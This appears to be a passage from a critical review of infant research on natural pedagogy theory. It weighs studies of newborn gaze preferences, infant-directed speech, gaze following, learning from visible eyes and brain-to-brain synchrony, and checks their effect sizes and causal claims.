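The babies in this experiment chose between upright and inverted faces, never between direct and averted gaze, although Silverstein (2020), in *Evaluating the Replicability and Specificity of Evidence for Natural Pedagogy Theory*, cites it as showing that the preference for direct gaze disappears when the contrast of the eyes is reversed. Farroni and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. A baby looking for eye contact needs to find a dark iris in a white eye. A baby looking only for faces also needs to find dark areas on a lighter surface, because light usually comes from above and leaves the eye sockets in shadow. Newborns did prefer a photograph of a face lit from above to one lit from below. The same mechanism might detect both faces and eye contact.

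Guellaï, Hausberger and colleagues (2020), in *Premises of social cognition*, separated the effect of eye contact from that of visual contrast in the eyes. They filmed women talking either into the camera or just above it, so that the same amount of white showed to the left and right of the iris. Thirty-two newborns, about two days old, each saw one kind of film for 75 seconds. They watched for an average of 58.6 seconds if the woman seemed to look at them and 33.1 seconds if she did not.

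The babies then saw photographs of the same woman and of a stranger. After direct gaze, 12 of 16 looked longer at the woman they had seen before, compared with 6 of 16 in the other group. Guellai and Streri (2011), in *Cues for Early Social Skills*, had already found that newborns recognized a talking face only if it had looked at them. But in the 2020 experiment, the babies in the direct-gaze group had watched the face for nearly twice as long, which could explain why they remembered it. The difference in watching time is better evidence than the difference in recognition. However, it is surprisingly large for such a small shift of the eyes, and raising the eyes may expose more white below the iris, so it would be good for another laboratory to repeat the experiment.

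Silverstein lists Vecera and Johnson (1995), *Gaze detection and the cortical processing of faces*, as evidence against a preference at birth. Beier and Spelke (2012), in *Infants' developing understanding of social gaze*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. They attribute the newborn's behaviour to a mechanism below the cortex that draws attention to anything resembling a face, and cite Vecera and Johnson's work as evidence that the cortex's role in responding to eye contact develops over the next four months.

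*Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants* is harder to reconcile with the other findings. At four months, babies at high risk of autism preferred a direct gaze, while babies at low risk did not. Most of the high-risk babies with this preference had not shown it at birth. This pattern would be surprising if looking longer at direct gaze were a good measure of readiness to learn from others. Perhaps ordinary four-month-olds understand eye contact well enough that they no longer need to stare at it, in which case a missing preference doesn't show a lack of understanding either.

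Other animals share some of these biases. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) compared human newborns with newly hatched chicks, because newborns have usually seen faces for several hours before they are tested, while chicks can be tested before they have seen any. Chicks that have never seen a face prefer face-like patterns, and Silverstein reports that their preference also depends on contrast. *Face detection mechanisms* reports the same preference for face-like patterns in tortoises that have never seen a face, and tortoises neither look after nor teach their young. Eyes can also be a threat. *Origins of Knowledge* cites experiments in which eye-like shapes made chickens freeze as if they had met a predator. These findings don't rule out a special human response to eye contact, but newborns' tendency to look at eyes could have evolved without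 teaching.

### Infant-directed speech and the baby's own name

In 1990 Robin Cooper and Richard Aslin tested 16 two-day-olds and 12 one-month-olds. Looking at a pattern turned on a recording of speech, and babies of both ages looked longer when the speech was directed at an infant than when it was directed at an adult.

The ManyBabies consortium later tested this preference around the world, using recordings of North American English and babies between 3 and 15 months old. The babies did show the preference, but it averaged only 0.35 standard deviations, about half of what the earlier literature had suggested. An experiment would need about 66 babies for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and one with 16 babies would find it only about a quarter of the time. Silverstein reports that the preference was strongest in North American babies and in older ones, although an earlier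 study had found that it declines with age.

Silverstein suggests that babies learn to like this way of speaking because pleasant things happen when they hear it. The age trend fits that idea well, but it doesn't rule out natural pedagogy, since Csibra expects babies to adjust their inborn settings to the voices around them. The claim that these settings are inborn depends on evidence from newborns, and the consortium tested no babies younger than three months.

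Babies may also like infant-directed speech for reasons unrelated to being addressed. Its melody is less predictable than that of ordinary speech, which may make it more interesting, and the speech may also convey affection. One study that Silverstein cites found increased blood flow in the brains of newborns who heard it while asleep, when they were presumably not expecting anyone to communicate with them.

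A baby's own name is a more specific cue than a sing-song voice, because it indicates which baby is being addressed. *What or where?* (Tauzin, Srdoc and Mueller, 2025) cites a 2010 study by Parise, Friederici and Striano as evidence that young infants are sensitive to their own names. In the 2025 paper's own experiment, an adult made eye contact with a 14-month-old, greeted him by name in infant-directed speech and pointed at one of two toys. She then swapped the toys and let him choose. The 24 babies tended to pick the toy that was now in the place she had pointed to. For another group she wore dark sunglasses, used an ordinary voice and left out the name, and those babies chose at random. They probably noticed that she was treating them differently, but we can't tell from this experiment which of the three changes mattered, or whether the second group was just less interested in her.

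### Objects that respond

To separate the effect of being responded to from the effects of an adult's face and voice, Deligianni, Senju and colleagues (2011), in *Automated Gaze-Contingent Objects Elicit Orientation Following in 8-Month-Old Infants*, showed 36 eight-month-olds a group of faceless coloured objects on a screen. For half of the babies, an eye-tracker made the central object move and make a sound a fraction of a second after the baby looked at it. After several such responses, the object turned towards one of two other objects. Each baby in the other half watched a recording of what one of the first group had seen, so the sights and sounds were the same but the object wasn't responding to that baby's gaze.

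When the object had responded to them, 15 babies mostly looked first at the target it turned to and one mostly looked the other way. Among babies who watched recordings, 10 mostly looked first at the target and 7 mostly looked the other way. The difference between the groups' average scores for first looks fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.073), but the differences in how often and how long they looked at the target were significant.

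This experiment is harder for the attention account to explain than the newborn preferences. While the object turned, both groups spent about 55% of the time looking at it, so they had the same chance to see which way it turned. The responsive object might still have made babies more alert without making them look longer.

Deligianni and colleagues suggest that the object's responses gave the babies an "illusion of being addressed", but they recognize that the babies may instead have taken the object for something that can see. If a lamp flickered every time you glanced at it, you might wonder whether it was watching you. If it then turned towards the door, you would probably look at the door, without supposing that the lamp wanted to tell you anything. The same ambiguity affects an earlier experiment by Movellan and Watson, in which ten-month-olds followed a robot's turns only if it had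 beeped and flashed in response to the infants.

Deligianni and colleagues add that contingent reactivity could help babies learn other cues. Newborns don't detect direct gaze in a face turned partly to the side, but four-month-olds do. A parent who looks at her baby from that angle often responds to what he does, and her responses could teach him that the look was meant for him.

### One signal or several?

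If eye contact, a certain tone of voice and a prompt response all signal that a message is coming, a baby's brain should treat them alike at some stage of processing. A 2013 study by Parise and Csibra supports this, finding that eye contact and infant-directed speech evoke similar brain responses in babies. Grossmann and colleagues found in 2008 that direct gaze activates the same brain structures in four-month-olds as in adults. Deligianni and colleagues cite this finding as evidence that babies process eye contact much as they process a smile.

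Other results suggest otherwise. As Silverstein notes, Grossmann and colleagues found in 2010 that separate brain regions handle gaze and voice in five-month-olds. In 2015 Lloyd-Fox and colleagues found that, in a more natural setting, six-month-olds' brain activity increased only when eye contact and infant-directed speech occurred together. If either cue were enough to tell a baby that someone is addressing him, it should have had some effect on its own. But real situations are ambiguous, and a baby might reasonably wait for a second cue before concluding that someone is talking to him.

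Brain responses alone can't show whether infants notice that they are being addressed. Two cues could evoke the same response just because both are exciting. They could also activate different regions because one is seen and the other heard, even if the infant draws the same conclusion from both.

Bosseler, Meltzoff and colleagues (2024), in *Infants' brain responses to social interaction predict future language growth*, recorded the brain activity of 21 five-month-olds while each was with a live adult. At times she faced the baby, smiled, responded to him and used infant-directed speech. At other times she turned 45 degrees away and talked to another adult in an ordinary voice. Brain regions involved in attention were more active when she was addressing the baby. Babies with more activity in these regions, and in one involved in producing speech, during this interaction had larger vocabularies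 at two years. Brain activity while she talked to the other adult didn't predict vocabulary. Bosseler and colleagues attribute the result to attention, and acknowledge that they tested the cues only together. The babies clearly registered the difference between the two situations, but so much changed at once that they could have registered it without recognizing that they were being addressed.

### What babies expect signals to do

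Some experimenters have tried to avoid these problems by having babies watch others communicate. *Infants' Expectations About the Kinds of Distal Effects Communicative Actions Can Induce* (Tauzin, Körtvélyesi and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments by Tauzin and Gergely in which unfamiliar animated characters took turns making sounds. Tauzin and Gergely reasoned that two characters who keep repeating the same sound can't be transmitting anything new. In the 2019 experiment, ten-month-olds followed a character's turn towards an object if the characters had exchanged varied tones, but not if the tones were always the same.

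In the 2018 experiment, a character looked for an object that had moved without its knowledge. If it had first exchanged varied tones with another character who knew the new location, 13-month-olds were surprised when it still searched in the old place. They seemed to assume that the other character had told it where the object was, an expectation that involves much more than a liking for certain sounds. Tauzin, Jacob and Gergely (2024), in *Early pragmatic expectations in human infancy*, draw on such findings to argue, against the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, that babies understand something about communication well before their first birthday.

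Tauzin and Gergely conclude that taking turns isn't enough without variety. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Deligianni and colleagues, where babies followed an object that made the same movement and sound every time. Babies may need less evidence when something responds to them than when they watch two strangers.

The four experiments from 2025, with 20 babies of about 13 months in each, tested what babies think a signal can cause. In the first, babies saw a drop-shaped character exchange varied tones with another like it. The character later chased six balls into a corner, where a screen hid them, then faced the screen and made a new series of tones. When the screen came down, the balls stood in two neat rows. In a comparison film, a snail-shaped character clicked at the screen instead. It had only ever repeated the same clicks, without getting an answer. The later experiments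 changed what was behind the screen.

| What the screen revealed | Looking time after varied tones | Looking time after repeated clicks | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The balls had lined up | 10.6 s | 14.4 s | 0.035 |
| Cubes had replaced the balls | 13.5 s | 9.6 s | 0.001 |
| Lifeless blocks, which the character had pushed there, had lined up | 12.6 s | 9.5 s | < 0.001 |
| Lifeless blocks had stayed where they were | 11.1 s | 10.3 s | 0.198 |

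Tauzin and colleagues interpret the longer looks as surprise, and conclude that babies expect a communicative signal to make others act, but not to change their bodies or move lifeless things. A simpler explanation for most of the results in the table is that varied tones may make babies more alert, and an alert baby may look longer at anything that has changed. This would account for the cubes and for both experiments with lifeless blocks, but not for the first experiment, where babies looked longer after the clicks. The case for real understanding therefore rests heavily on that result, the weakest of the three significant ones.

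The reactions to the clicks are puzzling too. Babies looked for 9.5 seconds at blocks that had somehow lined themselves up, and a different group looked for 10.3 seconds at blocks that hadn't moved. Blocks can't rearrange themselves, whatever noise comes first, so one would expect some surprise. The researchers reply that babies don't form expectations about what follows a meaningless noise, because the world is full of coincidences, such as leaves falling after a dog barks. That explains why babies wouldn't connect the clicks with the blocks, but not why they wouldn't be surprised that the blocks moved on their own.

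### From preferring a cue to understanding it

Babies may understand that one character is signalling to another without applying this to themselves, or the reverse. Silverstein cites Beier and Spelke's finding that babies become sensitive to eye contact between two other people only after ten months, long after they start responding when someone makes eye contact with them. It would therefore be odd to use what 13-month-olds expect of cartoon characters as evidence of how a newborn interprets his mother's gaze.

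A baby's preference shows that he can tell two things apart and that one holds his attention, but not that he expects a message. Some evidence suggests that newborns don't yet expect one. Silverstein reports that newborns prefer direct gaze from birth but that eye contact begins to comfort them only at about a month, perhaps because by then they have learned what tends to come with it. Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders (2021) reviewed 77 papers in *Do the Eyes Have It?* and suggest that eye gaze may become a truly ostensive cue only over the first two years. They also think that too few studies have compared gaze with non-social cues to allow strong conclusions.

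A better test would keep the sights and sounds the same and change only whom they are meant for. Deligianni and colleagues came close with their recordings, but a baby in their experiment could have followed the object because he thought it could see, rather than because he thought it was addressing him. To separate these explanations, the object could respond to the baby for a while and then, in front of him, start responding to someone else before it turns. The baby should still look where it turns if he follows it because he thinks it can see, but should be less inclined to if he follows it because he thinks it is addressing him.

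## Experiments on whether the cues do more than attract attention

The attention account predicts that babies will follow an adult's gaze after anything that makes them look at her face, not just after eye contact. Senju and Csibra tested this in their 2008 experiments with six-month-olds, and most of the later argument is about those experiments.

At the start of each video, a woman sitting between two toys looked down. For ten babies, she then looked into the camera for two seconds with her eyebrows raised before turning to one of the toys. For ten others, she kept looking down while a colourful cartoon moved on top of her head, and then she turned in the same way. The babies looked at her head for about as long during the cartoon (an average of 1.54 seconds per video) as during the eye contact (1.61 seconds). But only the babies in the eye-contact group tended to look first at the toy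 she turned to.

In the second experiment, two new groups of ten babies saw the cartoon videos while a woman's voice said "Hello". One group heard the greeting in infant-directed speech, and the other heard a flat, adult-directed version of the same length and volume. Only the babies who heard infant-directed speech followed the woman's gaze. This is the more convincing comparison because both groups saw the same pictures, though the livelier greeting might still have made babies more alert.

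Senju and Csibra concluded that six-month-olds follow gaze *only* after an ostensive cue. Their data show fairly clearly that babies followed gaze more after a cue than without one, since the two groups differed significantly in both experiments (p = 0.013 and p = 0.028). The evidence that babies don't follow gaze at all without a cue is much weaker, because with ten babies the average score had to be at least about 0.72 standard deviations above zero to be statistically significant.

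### The actress who shivered

Szufnarowska and colleagues suspected that the cartoon had drawn attention to itself rather than to the woman underneath it, so they wanted a control in which the woman did something striking but didn't address the baby. They showed 22 six-month-olds twenty videos each, in which an actress raised her head slightly with her eyes still lowered. For about two seconds, she looked at the baby, shivered, nodded, nodded while looking at the baby, or did nothing. She then turned to one of two toys. The shivering was a series of small, rapid shakes of the head, which people don't normally use to tell a baby that a message follows.

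The babies followed the woman's gaze after she looked at them and after she shivered, but not after she did nothing. The results for nodding fell just short of significance. Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that any attention-grabbing human action is enough to make babies follow gaze, and that "one of the central pillars of natural pedagogy is false".

The reply came within a month. Csibra, Hernik and colleagues, in *For the record* (2014), pointed out that the shivering study used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction and therefore reach significance more easily. By the two-tailed standard of the 2008 experiments, babies followed gaze reliably after direct gaze but not after shivering. The reported effect sizes were also more than twice too large. The right formula for comparing one group's average with zero is

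d = t / √n

where t is the test statistic and n is the number of babies. For shivering, t was 2.045 and n was 22, so d is 0.44, whereas the paper gives 0.89.

The correction is right, but the results still don't support the original claim. The same formula gives 0.46 for direct gaze. The two-tailed p-values are about 0.04 for direct gaze and 0.05 for shivering, on either side of the usual cutoff. That difference is too small to conclude that babies follow gaze after one and not the other.

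A more serious objection is that every baby in the shivering study saw every kind of video. Senju and Csibra had shown each baby only one kind to avoid carry-over effects, in which something a baby sees early in a session changes how he responds later. A baby who has just watched several women look at him might still expect them to communicate when one of them shivers. This could have happened, but carry-over should also have led babies to follow the actress's gaze when she did nothing, and they didn't follow it then. To explain both results, a defender of natural pedagogy has to suppose that the earlier eye contact made babies take a shiver as a signal but had no effect when the woman sat still.

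Csibra and colleagues had another explanation for the results from the videos in which she sat still. Babies looked at her head for at least a quarter of a second less during these videos than during the others, so they were less likely to notice her turning. This is reasonable, but it means that where a baby is looking could explain why direct gaze worked better than no cue in this experiment.

The claim that shivering leads babies to follow gaze by increasing their attention needs evidence of attention other than the gaze following itself. *Physiological arousal explains infant gaze following in various social contexts* compares babies' responses to a woman who opened her eyes and looked at them, one who kept her eyes closed, and one who shook her head with her eyes closed. It attributes whether the babies follow gaze to their bodily arousal. Researchers can measure arousal separately from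 gaze following, so this version of the attention account isn't circular. It doesn't exclude natural pedagogy, however, because a baby who realizes that someone is addressing him may well become aroused.

Szufnarowska and colleagues also suggested that the cartoon's sudden disappearance might have confused the babies. Csibra and colleagues replied that babies in the second experiment saw the same cartoon disappear and still followed the woman's gaze if they had heard infant-directed speech. That makes confusion an unlikely explanation, unless the voice helped babies recover from it. Szufnarowska and colleagues proposed shining a spotlight on the woman's face instead, which would draw attention to her without covering her.

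### Larger samples

In 2018 Gustaf Gredebäck, Kim Astor and Christine Fawcett avoided the carry-over problem by showing different conditions to different babies. They tested 94 six-month-olds, more than twice as many as Senju and Csibra tested in their two experiments combined, and found gaze following with and without communicative cues. In *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*, Silverstein, Feng and colleagues (2021) note that these babies followed the woman's gaze after she shivered and even when she gave no cue at all.

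This is the best evidence against the claim that babies need an ostensive cue to follow gaze, and researchers should now give up that claim. The result also counts against Szufnarowska and colleagues' conclusion that babies need something attention-grabbing before they will follow a head turn. The babies in their study didn't follow without a cue, but that may be because the study had too few babies to show a small effect, or because the babies weren't looking at the woman's head when she turned.

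The weaker claim that ostensive cues make gaze following more likely could be true even if the stronger one is false. Hernik and Broesch (2019), in *Infant gaze following depends on communicative signals*, note that earlier studies of babies around six months old had found either more gaze following in communicative situations or no difference, but never less. Their own study supports the weaker claim, though not strongly.

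Researchers took a portable eye-tracker to Tanna, an island in Vanuatu where parents spend less time face to face with their babies than Western parents do. They tested 22 babies aged five to seven months in the families' homes, using videos of local women and the cartoon from Senju and Csibra's second experiment. A voice said "Rewuto", which means "Hello" in the Lenakel language, in either infant-directed or adult-directed speech. After infant-directed speech, the babies looked longer and more often at the toy the woman had turned to than at the other one. After adult-directed speech, they showed no reliable preference. They had watched her head turn for about the same proportion of the time in both cases (69% and 72%), so infant-directed speech had not simply made them look at her more.

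But the babies showed no tendency to look *first* at the correct toy after either greeting, and the first look was Senju and Csibra's main measure. Hernik and Broesch note that more than a third of their sample was under six months old, and that Swedish five-month-olds had shown the same mixed results. The direct comparison between the two greetings was significant only on a one-tailed test, the same lenient standard that Hernik and his co-authors had pointed out in the shivering study. Every baby also saw both conditions, which risked carry-over from one to the other. This design was sensible given the limited time on the island, and the researchers reduced the risk by using a different actress for each greeting and a break of about 14 minutes between them.

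The largest test of the original procedure, *The development of gaze following in monolingual and bilingual infants* (Byers-Heinlein, Tsui and colleagues, 2020), examined whether babies who hear two languages follow gaze more than babies who hear one. Bilingual babies hear two names for the same object, so an adult's gaze might be especially useful to them for working out what a word means. Eleven laboratories in eight countries showed babies Senju and Csibra's eye-contact videos, and the final sample contained 93 babies aged six to nine months and 229 aged 12 to 15 months. The two language groups followed gaze about equally well. In the combined model of all the data, a monolingual baby of average age for the sample looked first at the correct toy about 73% of the time.

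The table puts the first-look results on the same scale. Each value is the reported t divided by the square root of the number of babies, except for the Vanuatu figures, which the researchers report directly, and the last row, which gives the laboratories' combined estimate.

| Study | Babies | Before the woman turned | Size of the tendency to look first where she turned (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senju and Csibra | 10 | Eye contact | 1.30 |
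| Senju and Csibra | 10 | Cartoon over her head | Below 0.26 |
| Senju and Csibra | 10 | Cartoon and infant-directed "Hello" | 0.95 |
| Senju and Csibra | 10 | Cartoon and adult-directed "Hello" | Below 0.44 |
| Szufnarowska and colleagues | 22 | Direct gaze | 0.46 |
| Szufnarowska and colleagues | 22 | Shivering | 0.44 |
| Szufnarowska and colleagues | 22 | Nodding | 0.37 |
| Szufnarowska and colleagues | 22 | Nodding with direct gaze | 0.36 |
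| Szufnarowska and colleagues | 22 | Nothing | −0.26 |
| Hernik and Broesch | 22 | Cartoon and infant-directed greeting | 0.21 |
| Hernik and Broesch | 22 | Cartoon and adult-directed greeting | 0.04 |
| Byers-Heinlein and colleagues | 48 monolingual babies, 6–9 months | Eye contact | 0.79 |

The two largest effects come from the smallest groups, as one would expect if small studies are published mainly when their results are striking. Still, 0.79 is a large effect for infant research, so gaze following after eye contact is real. However, the laboratories had to exclude almost a third of otherwise eligible babies for looking too few times from the face to a toy. Every baby in this project saw eye contact, so the result doesn't show whether eye contact made any difference.

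### A robot that learned to follow gaze

Levels of gaze following were also similar among 809 nine-month-olds from Uganda, Zimbabwe, Sweden and Bhutan (Gredebäck, Astor and colleagues, 2025, *Infant Gaze Following Is Stable Across Markedly Different Cultures*). This could mean that babies don't have to learn to follow gaze. But adults everywhere look at interesting things, so babies everywhere could also learn that following an adult's gaze leads to something interesting.

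A robot built by Nagai and colleagues shows how such learning could work. As Silverstein and colleagues describe it, the robot had a camera and a simple neural network that converted an image of a person's face into a command to turn the robot's head. Each round of training began with the camera pointing at the experimenter's face. She held up an object and looked at it, and the robot turned its head. The training program left the network unchanged if the object was now in the middle of the camera's view, and otherwise made random changes to its connections. Connections that produced good turns therefore tended to survive. The robot eventually followed the experimenter's gaze in images it had not been trained on, although nothing in its network represented what she intended.

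The robot learned to follow sideways looks before vertical ones because the images of the experimenter's face varied more horizontally, which gave the network more to learn from. Silverstein and colleagues reasoned that babies should learn in the same order if they learn in a similar way, whereas a baby who follows gaze because he expects a message has no obvious reason to learn one before the other.

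Silverstein and colleagues tested 20 six-month-olds, 40 twelve-month-olds and 20 eighteen-month-olds. Each baby saw a photograph of a woman looking straight at them, with copies of an object to her left and right and above and below her. Then her eyes moved to one of the four objects while her head stayed still. The researchers measured what share of the baby's looking at the objects went to the one she was looking at, so random looking would score 25%. Twelve-month-olds scored 34% when she looked sideways and 18% when she looked up or down. Eighteen-month-olds scored 34% and 17%. The researchers concluded that babies, like the robot, learn to follow gaze in stages.

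A preference for looking sideways would explain these figures more simply. A baby who ignores the woman's eyes but spends two thirds of his looking time on the left and right objects will give each of them about 33% of it, and each of the other two about 17%. He will score 33% when the woman looks sideways and 17% when she looks up or down, almost exactly as the older babies did. Silverstein and colleagues checked for a general difficulty with looking up and down by showing babies a single object in one of the four places, and found none. However, a baby with only one object to look at can't show which of four he prefers. The control they suggest, in which one of four objects flashes while the face stays still, would help.

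The six-month-olds' results are confusing too. The paper reports that they performed no better than chance, which natural pedagogy wouldn't predict, because the woman had looked at them first. Yet their average scores were 33% and 34%, as high as the older babies' best. With the reported spread of scores, these averages should give t-values of about 1.9 and 1.8, but the paper reports 0.36 and −1.13, so some numbers must be wrong. The experiment therefore adds little to the case for reward learning.

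The robot is better evidence because it shows that a learner can acquire gaze following without understanding anyone's intentions. It doesn't show that babies lack this understanding, since, as Silverstein and colleagues acknowledge, a baby could learn to follow gaze through rewards and still understand that someone is trying to tell him something.

### Looking at an object and learning about it

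Babies may look where an adult looks and remember nothing about what they saw. If ostensive cues prepare babies to learn, the cues might affect what they remember even when the cues don't affect where they look.

Michel and Thiele (2025), in *Revisiting the Object‐Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues*, review twenty years of experiments that measure learning separately. In a typical one, an adult looks at an object while the baby watches. After a short break, the baby sees that object next to another one that is new to him or that nobody had looked at. Babies usually get bored with things they have taken in fully, so a baby who remembers the first object should look longer at the second. Some researchers calculate the preference as

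P = 100 × N / (N + F)

where N is the time he spends looking at the new object and F is the time he spends looking at the familiar one. A baby who looks at the new object for six seconds and the familiar one for four scores 60, and a baby with no preference scores 50.

In a 2020 experiment with 140 nine-month-olds, a large sample for this field, Okumura, Kanakogi, Kobayashi and Itakura used object learning to compare ostensive cues with cues that merely attract attention. Okumura writes in *業績説明書*, a Japanese summary of this and related research, that either kind of cue made babies more likely to follow an adult's gaze, but the attention-grabbing cue alone wasn't enough in the learning test. One would expect this pattern if Szufnarowska and colleagues were right about gaze following but ostensive cues still had their own effect on learning.

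A single experiment is not enough to settle the dispute, though Okumura considers it settled. One reason for doubt is that eye contact has had inconsistent effects on this kind of learning. In one pair of experiments that Michel and Thiele list, eye contact made seven-month-olds prefer the new object more strongly but made no significant difference to five-month-olds. A lack of preference is also hard to interpret. A baby may look equally at two objects because he remembers neither, or because he had time to learn both. Babies who have taken in only part of an object sometimes prefer to look at it again, which would shift the score in the opposite direction.

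Other experiments also show that following a gaze doesn't always help a baby learn. In 2013 Okumura and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds videos of a person or a robot looking at an object. The babies followed the gaze of both, but only the person's gaze improved their learning about the object. *Infants’ Selectively Pay Attention to the Information They Receive* compared a speaker of the baby's own language with a foreign speaker. Twelve-month-olds followed the native speaker's gaze in 82% of trials and the foreign speaker's in 89%, yet babies paid selective attention to the information that came from the native speaker. Researchers therefore can't use gaze following as a measure of learning. These results don't show that ostensive cues caused the difference, because the experiments varied who was looking, not whether the baby had been addressed.

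### Learning from a speaker whose eyes are visible

In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Communications* that varied whether babies could see a speaker's eyes while keeping the speaker the same. According to the University of Cambridge, babies in Britain and Singapore watched videos of a woman speaking three nonsense languages. Each language consisted of repeated three-syllable groups, so learning it meant noticing which syllables went together. For one language she wore clear glasses, for another partly shaded ones, and for the third dark glasses that hid her eyes completely.

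Afterwards, the woman spoke phrases from the languages along with made-up words that the babies had not heard. The researchers expected babies to look longer when they heard something unfamiliar, so they judged what the babies had learned by the difference in looking time. The babies had learned only the language that she spoke with her eyes fully visible. They had looked at the screen for about the same time whichever glasses she wore. Babies in Singapore watched more than babies in Britain, perhaps because the speaker's ethnicity was less familiar to them, but they didn't learn more.

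The result counts against the simplest attention account, in which eye contact helps babies only by making them look for longer. Attention could still explain the result if visible eyes make babies more alert without keeping their gaze on the screen for longer, or if dark glasses are strange enough to distract them from the speech. The conclusion that babies learned nothing from the other two languages also rests on null results, which don't rule out weaker learning.

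Zhang and colleagues recorded the woman's brain activity with electrodes on her head while she made the videos, then recorded the brain activity of 42 babies aged eight to ten months as they watched. When the woman's eyes were fully visible, the babies' brain activity was synchronized with hers, and the degree of synchrony was a better predictor of learning than the babies' own brain activity.

### What the synchrony measures

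Two brain signals can rise and fall together for many reasons, so researchers often use a measure with a direction. Zhang and colleagues describe the synchrony as unidirectional, from adult to infant. Earlier work from the same team, *Speaker gaze increases information coupling between infant and adult brains*, used a measure called partial directed coherence, which is based on an idea called Granger causality. A researcher first tries to predict the baby's brain signal x at each moment from its own recent past. She then adds the recent past of the adult's signal y and checks whether the prediction improves. With only one past moment, the two models are

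x(t) = a₁·x(t − 1) + e(t)

x(t) = a₂·x(t − 1) + b·y(t − 1) + u(t)

Here e and u are the prediction errors. A common measure of the improvement is

G = ln[Var(e) / Var(u)]

If the adult's signal doesn't improve the prediction, the two error variances are equal and G is 0. If adding the signal reduces the error variance from 10 to 8, G is ln(10/8), or about 0.22. Partial directed coherence applies the same idea to several signals at once and separates the result by frequency.

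In the earlier work, 17 babies watched videos of an adult singing nursery rhymes, and another 19 heard the same adult sing in person. In both experiments, the adult's brain activity helped predict the babies' brain activity, and helped more when the adult looked at the babies. This was also true when the adult's head was turned 20 degrees away and only the eyes faced the baby, so the babies were responding to the eyes and not just to a full view of the face.

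Despite its name, Granger causality measures prediction, not causation. When a baby watches a recording, any influence must run from the speaker to the baby, but it is indirect. Her brain controls her voice, and his brain responds to the sound. Her brain activity could therefore help predict his simply because he is processing her speech. If he processes it more thoroughly when he can see her eyes, synchrony will rise whether or not the synchrony itself is useful.

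Synchrony itself could help a child learn. Neurons cycle rapidly between being more and less responsive, and the brain is more likely to register something that arrives at a responsive moment. *Using Optogenetic Dyadic Animal Models to Elucidate the Neural Basis* suggests that a parent's gaze or touch resets the timing of these cycles in the child, so the child's brain is ready for the words if the parent then speaks at the right moment. If so, an ostensive cue could prepare a baby to learn without the baby recognizing any intention.

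### Why mediation doesn't prove a cause

The title of the 2026 paper states that the coupling "mediates" the babies' selection of what to learn. In other words, seeing the speaker's eyes increases synchrony, and the increase in synchrony accounts for at least some of the increase in learning. Researchers usually test such a claim with two equations. Let X be 1 if the eyes are visible and 0 if they aren't, M the synchrony and L the learning:

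M = aX + error

L = c·X + b·M + error

The mediated effect is a × b, and c is the effect the eyes have by other routes. Suppose visible eyes raise synchrony by 2 units and, among babies with the same view of the speaker, each extra unit of synchrony goes with 3 more points on the learning test. The mediated effect is then 2 × 3 = 6 points.

The researchers chose which glasses the woman wore, so they can treat a as the effect of seeing her eyes. But they did not control how synchronized each baby was, so b could reflect something else that differs between babies or between moments. For example, if an alert baby both tracks the speech more closely and remembers more of it, synchrony will be correlated with learning. The equations will then still give b = 3, even if changing a baby's synchrony would not affect what he learned.

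This worry is plausible. *Maternal chemosignals enhance infant-adult brain-to-brain synchrony* reports that babies interacting with a stranger looked at the stranger's face more, showed more positive arousal and seemed more at ease when their mother's body odour was present. Only the increase in looking was directly linked to the increase in synchrony. Zhang and colleagues found no difference in how long babies looked at the screen, so looking time is an unlikely explanation for their result, though less visible changes in attention remain possible.

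To test whether synchrony causes learning, researchers have to change it directly. *A developmental framework of interpersonal neural synchrony* describes an experiment that did this by applying weak alternating currents to the heads of an instructor and a learner. The learner learned a song better when the currents were in step. This supports a causal role for synchrony, but the currents also synchronized the pair's movements, which may have improved the learning instead.

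Listeners' brain responses often lag behind the speaker's, as one would expect if the speaker were driving them, but *Enhanced word learning and neural synchrony during children’s storytelling* notes that not all studies find this lag. *Learning with others*, a study of 27 natural teaching sessions, found that learning went with high neural synchrony when teacher and learner looked at each other, but with low synchrony in some of the same brain regions when both were attending to the material. More synchrony therefore probably does not always mean more learning.

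Even if synchrony is a by-product, seeing the speaker's eyes improved learning in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. This result and those of Okumura and colleagues support the claim that ostensive cues can help a baby learn from something he would have looked at or listened to anyway. The benefit may fade as children get older, or may depend on the task. Neuroscience News' *Masks Don’t Muffle Word Learning* reports that two- and three-year-olds learned new words just as well when something covered the speaker's eyes. By that age, children may have enough other ways of telling that someone is talking to them.

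## Experiments on whether infants generalize what is shown to them

The genericity bias implies that a baby learns different things from the same event when an adult addresses him than when no adult does. When addressed, he should remember what is general and neglect what is true only here and now. This is a more unusual prediction than that ostensive cues help babies learn, which most of the rival theories could accommodate.

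### A new object or a new place

An object's appearance helps a baby recognize others of its kind, but its location usually doesn't. In *Communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, Yoon, Johnson and Csibra (2008) tested whether nine-month-olds remember an object's appearance or its location. In some videos, a woman looked at the baby, said "Hey baby!" in infant-directed speech and pointed to an unfamiliar object. In others, she looked only at the object, said "What's this?" in an ordinary voice and tried to reach it. Screens then hid the scene for a few seconds. When they opened, the baby saw the same object in the same place, the same object in a new place, or a new object in the old place.

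Babies tend to look longer at a change they notice. After a woman addressed them and pointed at an object, 24 babies looked longer if a new object had replaced it, but not if it had moved. After she reached for the object, they looked longer if it had moved, but not if it had been replaced.

Psychologists call this a double dissociation, because each condition goes with better memory for one feature and worse memory for the other. This is stronger evidence than better memory overall, since anything that makes babies more alert should help them remember both features. If babies who see the reach notice 40% of new objects and 70% of new places, extra alertness might raise these figures to 60% and 85%, but it wouldn't raise the first to 70% and lower the second to 40%. Silverstein writes that, of the evidence for the theory's most specific claim, only this experiment cannot easily be explained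 by low-level mechanisms.

However, the double dissociation could come from the difference between pointing and reaching rather than from the ostensive cues. Someone who wants to grasp an object needs to know exactly where it is, so a reach may draw a baby's attention to the object's position.

### Two failed replications

Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues (2019), in *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, made two preregistered attempts to replicate the result. In the first, they tested 42 nine-month-olds and kept the data from 24. They made the pointing and the reaching equally long, because in the original videos the pointing hand was on screen for 6.8 seconds and the reaching hand for only 4.5. They also placed the object out of the actress's reach, instead of using bars to keep her from it as the original videos had.

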